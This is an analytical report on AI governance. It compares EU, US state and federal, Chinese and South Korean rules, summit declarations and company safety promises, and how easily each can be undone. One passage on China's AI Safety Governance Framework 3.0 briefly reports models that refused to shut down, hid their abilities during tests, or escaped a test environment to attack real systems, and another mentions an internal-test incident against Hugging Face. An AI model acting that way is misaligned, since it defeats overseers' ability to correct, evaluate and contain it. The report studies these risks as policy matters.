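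The regulation was published more than 13 months after Poland's proposal and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original high-risk rules would have applied automatically. Delay helps opponents of a bill but works against them once it becomes law, because they then have to gather a majority in time to change it. They also risk getting changes they did not want. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Omnibus added new prohibited practices to the Act.

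### Can Washington override state AI laws?

Congress can preempt American states' AI laws even if the states' own legislators still support them. Supporters of preemption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. CCIA, a technology industry trade group, estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. But according to Broadband Breakfast, $561 billion of this is tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

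CCIA president Matt Schruers warned that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak objection to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which are similar and aimed mainly at very large developers. It is stronger against broader laws on how businesses use AI.

| Date | Attempt to override state laws | What happened |
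|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI rules, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | National standard in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump's executive order against "onerous" state laws | The Justice Department joined lawsuits; other steps stalled |
| March 2026 | White House plan for Congress to stop states regulating AI development | No statute followed |
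| June 2026 | Draft House bill with a three-year freeze on such rules | Its sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July |
| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that federal law overrides some state laws | The FTC asked for comments |

Republicans as well as Democrats resisted. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee helped defeat the ten-year ban. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order to curb state AI laws* reports that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri welcomed the failure of the defence bill provision.

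Trump's order of December 2025 could not cancel state laws, because a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to override them. Instead, it created a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's list of objectionable laws and the steps planned at two other agencies had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

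The main court case concerned Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. xAI argued that the law would force it to change the output of its model Grok, and that the required disclosures were compelled speech, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). If a court accepted the disclosure argument, developers could try it against SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure duties.

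No court got that far. All sides asked for a pause while Colorado reconsidered its law, and on 14 May its governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement. The lawsuit may have sped up the legislators, but Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) notes that Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes ever since he signed the original. He had published his plan for a weaker law in March, before xAI sued.

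In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. A federal judge was considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither law regulates how developers handle catastrophic risks.

### Did the pressure change what states or developers did?

The pressure had its clearest effect in Utah, where the frontier AI bill failed after the White House opposed it. Its author, Doug Fiefia, told the panel Keith covered that he would reintroduce it next session. Trump's order seems to have mattered much less in states run by Democrats. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois then passed a stricter law than New York's or California's.

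Developers also kept preparing for SB 53. Anthropic published its compliance framework eight days after the order, and xAI published a stronger version of its safety framework on 30 December. Both could have waited if they had expected the order to stop California from enforcing the law. xAI's update is especially good evidence because the company was willing to fight a state law in court a few months later.

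Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that by early December 2026, Congress had passed no preemption statute, and neither the task force nor the FTC's legal theory had produced a ruling. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from adding to developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's November outline would make federal law a minimum and let states keep stricter rules.

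A federal floor also requires someone to decide which law is stricter. For example, a federal bill might require audits twice a year but give developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York requires a report within 72 hours and no audit. A court could compare the rules one at a time and keep New York's deadline, or compare the laws as a whole and strike the deadline down. The three-year freeze in the June draft would have avoided this question, but Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

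Neither the new Democratic Congress nor Trump is likely to accept the other's federal rules, and this stalemate protects the laws that states already have.

### Can a declaration last by demanding less?

The 2024 election ended American support for both Biden's executive order on AI and the summits' safety agenda. The United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Seoul Declaration in 2024, but it refused to sign in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked the order. His vice-president, JD Vance, said at the summit that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The United States signed again in New Delhi a year later.

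Trump had to revoke Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to end the duties it imposed, but he could leave the Bletchley Declaration alone because it imposed none. Although the United States is still a signatory, developers can't infer from this what the current government wants.

The New Delhi declaration may last because it requires almost nothing, so a new president would have little reason to renounce it. But the United States refused to sign the Paris statement even though it was mild, which suggests that political symbolism matters too. The statement emphasised inclusion and sustainability, which the new administration did not emphasise.

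A text that lasts for this reason does not gain influence over time. The summits' scientific report and network of testing institutes also survived the changes in American policy, and they are more useful.

Companies' promises from the summits partly survived the change of president. Before Trump took office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted to FedScoop that he would not fully honour the voluntary commitments companies had made to Biden. American companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft nevertheless published safety frameworks around the Paris deadline, while their own government was turning away from AI safety. They had promised this to several governments and to the public, so losing Washington's support did not release them. Several have since weakened their frameworks, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause.

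Trump's accord with six companies could be more fragile, because it depends on one politician. The task force he later created reports to him and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The next president could close it in January 2029 without anyone else's approval.

### What does it take to undo each instrument?

| | Who has to act | Speed in a recent case | What remains |
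|---|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | A legislature, often with a president's or governor's approval, or a court | More than 13 months for the EU to delay one part of the AI Act | Every duty the change leaves alone |
| **Executive order** | The president alone | One day | Finished work and the statute behind the order |
| **Declaration** | Nobody, since a government can ignore it | Under nine months from the American signature in Seoul to the refusal in Paris | The text and its signatures |
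| **Company promise** | The company's managers or board | No minimum | Staff and procedures, until the company changes them |

SB 53 makes it slightly harder for a large developer to undo a promise. The developer has to explain material changes to its framework, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make them.

How long a rule is likely to last also affects what companies do while it is in force. Suppose a company can answer a government's questions by hand for $1 million a month, or spend $15 million on a system that answers them at almost no further cost. The system is worth building only if the rule lasts more than 15 months. Biden's order lasted slightly less than that, so a company that built the system on the first day would have spent more than it saved. A company that expects a statute to last ten years has a much better reason to build it.

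Statutes have been easiest to weaken before they apply. Colorado replaced its law weeks before it was due to take effect, the EU delayed its high-risk rules with days to go, and New York cut the RAISE Act's penalties nine months in advance. SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were already in force, and legislators did not change them. Companies that have already paid to comply gain less from a repeal, and may want their rivals to keep paying too.

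These are only five cases, and other explanations are possible. Colorado's governor disliked his state's law from the start, and the EU could not fine model developers until August 2026, so the developers had little reason to fight for repeal. If the pattern holds, opponents of Illinois's compulsory audits have until 1 January 2028 to weaken them.

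## Does the answer differ for China and for countries without leading developers?

China's laws have changed what AI developers release and how they label it. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, however, have not published the safety frameworks they promised. China's binding rules mostly concern content, and its main texts on catastrophic risks have little or no legal force. Countries with few or no leading developers can probably influence developers more through a joint declaration than through a law of their own, unless they have a large market.

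### What must developers do before a release in China?

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to include most chatbots. Before release, the provider must pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reliable. A national standard from 2025 explains how to test for 31 kinds of risk and sets numerical pass marks, though it is only a recommendation.

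A Chinese regulator can therefore keep a service from the public until it passes, which California can't do under SB 53.

Cui (2025) reported that providers had filed 64 generative AI services in China by December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It was 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local regulators had also registered 955 applications that run on models already filed. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) states that these figures count neither models nor companies.

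Since 1 September 2025, AI services in China have also had to put a visible label on AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that all the mainstream Chinese platforms introduced labelling and published their methods once the rule took effect. By contrast, most of the largest developers ignored the EU's duty to publish training-data summaries for at least five months. Labelling is cheaper than publishing these summaries and doesn't help anyone sue, but Chinese companies could also expect quick enforcement. Compliance was still incomplete. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes the CAC acting against missing labels, both visible and hidden, in late 2025.

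China enforces its AI rules much more often than Europe or California does. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to a July bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree (2026). Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that the regulator can take down services that haven't been filed, and that the founder of one chatbot company faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated.

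Chinese ministries and regulators can also issue many rules without waiting for a legislature. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, many of them in AI. Companies had to register exports of these technologies from that day, although the public still had a month to comment on the list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

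### Do China's rules cover severe risks?

| Text | Date | Legal force | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Pass a security assessment and file the service before release |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding | Label AI-made content visibly and in its metadata |
| Measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Binding | Assess safety before launch, and again at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |
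| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Government guidelines | Get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Not binding | Prevent misuse and loss of control, among many other risks |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. Even the measures on human-like services, summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, require a new assessment when a service gains users rather than when its model gains dangerous abilities. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led safety benchmark announced in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

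Chinese officials take severe AI risks seriously. A government-guided framework first described AI escaping human control in September 2024, and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The framework's latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It also treats other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

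The filing duty would not have prevented an accident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because it applies to public services and OpenAI's models were in an internal test. China's general network security rules might have required a report afterwards. Mondaq notes that ordinary network operators have four hours to report a relatively serious incident, compared with 72 hours in New York's AI law. But a separate guide to generative AI emergencies gives serious violations of socialist values and large data leaks as examples of what providers should report.

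China may soon have a stronger rule, because it has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group, told Reuters that the standard would be the first in the world (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). If it requires developers to contain agents during testing, China would have a binding rule on a problem that the EU AI Act may not cover.

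### What happened to Chinese companies' promises?

None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a safety framework by June 2026. Five signatories from other countries had not published one either, so the failure is not unique to Chinese companies.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed separate Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix security flaws. In July 2025, the alliance added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. DeepSeek did not sign this second version, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

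There is little public evidence that companies kept these promises. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a safety framework for only one of five agents from companies incorporated in China, though it notes that companies may follow safety practices without documenting them publicly.

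DeepSeek then published a risk management policy on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers and sets out how the company assesses risks and approves releases. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but its policy is much closer to what they require than anything the three Chinese signatories had published by June.

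DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are almost exactly the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, and the policy also uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk". DeepSeek published it four months after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. The EU's law is therefore a more likely influence than the Seoul summit. Another possible influence is a model framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, which covers several of the same risks and sets "red lines" that developers should not cross.

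### Did international texts shape the Chinese ones?

China's main rule on generative AI took effect almost three months before the first summit, at Bletchley, so the summits can't have caused it. China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes are older still, dating from 2022 and January 2023.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the industry commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that they were "directly inspired by Seoul", citing similar promises and some identical language. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had also approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the companies knew about the text.

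Chinese officials credit a domestic source for their safety frameworks. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the first two versions implemented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. But Singer explains that a policy idea in China needs Chinese roots to remain legitimate, so officials would have reason to play down any foreign source they had used.

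Singer is probably right about the wording, but the Chinese companies left out the risk thresholds, the most demanding part of the Seoul text. Their commitments put more emphasis on data security, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the government was trying to encourage the industry.

However, a Chinese company may find a voluntary promise harder to ignore. The industry ministry guides the alliance that collected the commitments, and an earlier pledge from the alliance was part of the basis for China's rules on algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs therefore has reason to expect its promise to become law.

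### Why do small markets give regulators little power?

China can impose its rules on foreign companies because so many people there use AI. ABC Color reports more than 700 million generative AI users. Even Apple had to file its Apple Intelligence service with Chinese regulators, and in November 2026 it completed a filing that extends the service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

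Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $20 million in a small country and $4 billion in the EU, and a new testing rule would cost it $50 million a year. It would pay to stay in the EU, but it would rather leave the small country. The small country's government could fine the developer, but might struggle to collect if it has no office or assets there. Blocking the service would mainly hurt the country's own users, and people could still download open-weight models.

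The small country could copy the EU's rule instead. The developer would already have paid for the tests, so it would have no reason to leave. But the country's law would then have little influence, because the developer would have run the same tests without it. The law would matter mainly if the EU later weakened its own rule.

Small countries can also combine their markets. Most EU members have no leading AI developer and would face the same problem alone, but few developers would give up the whole EU market. Combining markets would help poorer countries less. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so even a large group of these countries might be a small market for a developer.

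Many governments would also struggle to enforce a demanding law. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study relies on public information, and staff from Chinese AI companies contributed to it, but most governments do seem unable to test a frontier model. They can learn more from joint tests by the international network of institutes, or from documents that California requires developers to publish.

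Declarations let small countries influence texts that leading developers might sign. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control and, seven weeks later, signed the Paris Declaration alongside Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Norway could hardly have obtained the companies' promise about shutting down models by threatening to close its market to them. However, there is no evidence that the Call for Control caused the companies to sign in Paris, or that they have since changed how they shut models down.

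Governments without leading developers may want other things from international meetings. In his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked AI safety in poorer countries to inclusion, capable institutions and fair access to computing power and data. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe and fair development. Such bodies could help their members use AI safely even if they have no power over the companies that build it.

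### South Korea tried both

South Korea has used both a declaration and a law to influence foreign developers. It is an imperfect example of a country without leading developers, because the Korean company Naver has published a safety framework. But the country does depend on American frontier models and Chinese open-weight ones.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Foreign providers with no Korean office must appoint a local representative if they are large enough, for example if they have at least a million daily users in Korea. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses, must assess and reduce risks.

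The maximum fine under Korea's act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much every 13 seconds. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act therefore gives a foreign developer little reason to delay a valuable model, though the developer may still comply because appointing a representative is cheap and ignoring the regulator could damage its business in Korea.

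Much of the act concerns how people use AI in ten "high-impact" areas, such as health care, hiring and lending. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that the government has received only about ten requests to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, and is already revising its guidelines. The article also criticises South Korea for having no national system to control what AI agents are allowed to do.

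By contrast, the summit that South Korea co-hosted in 2024 probably led several foreign companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, to publish safety frameworks when they did. There is no comparable evidence yet that the AI Basic Act has changed how a foreign developer handles severe risks. South Korea's declaration therefore seems to have influenced foreign developers more than its law has, but few countries get to host a summit, and Britain helped obtain the promises. The law is also less than a year old, and the government can't start fining companies until at least January 2027.
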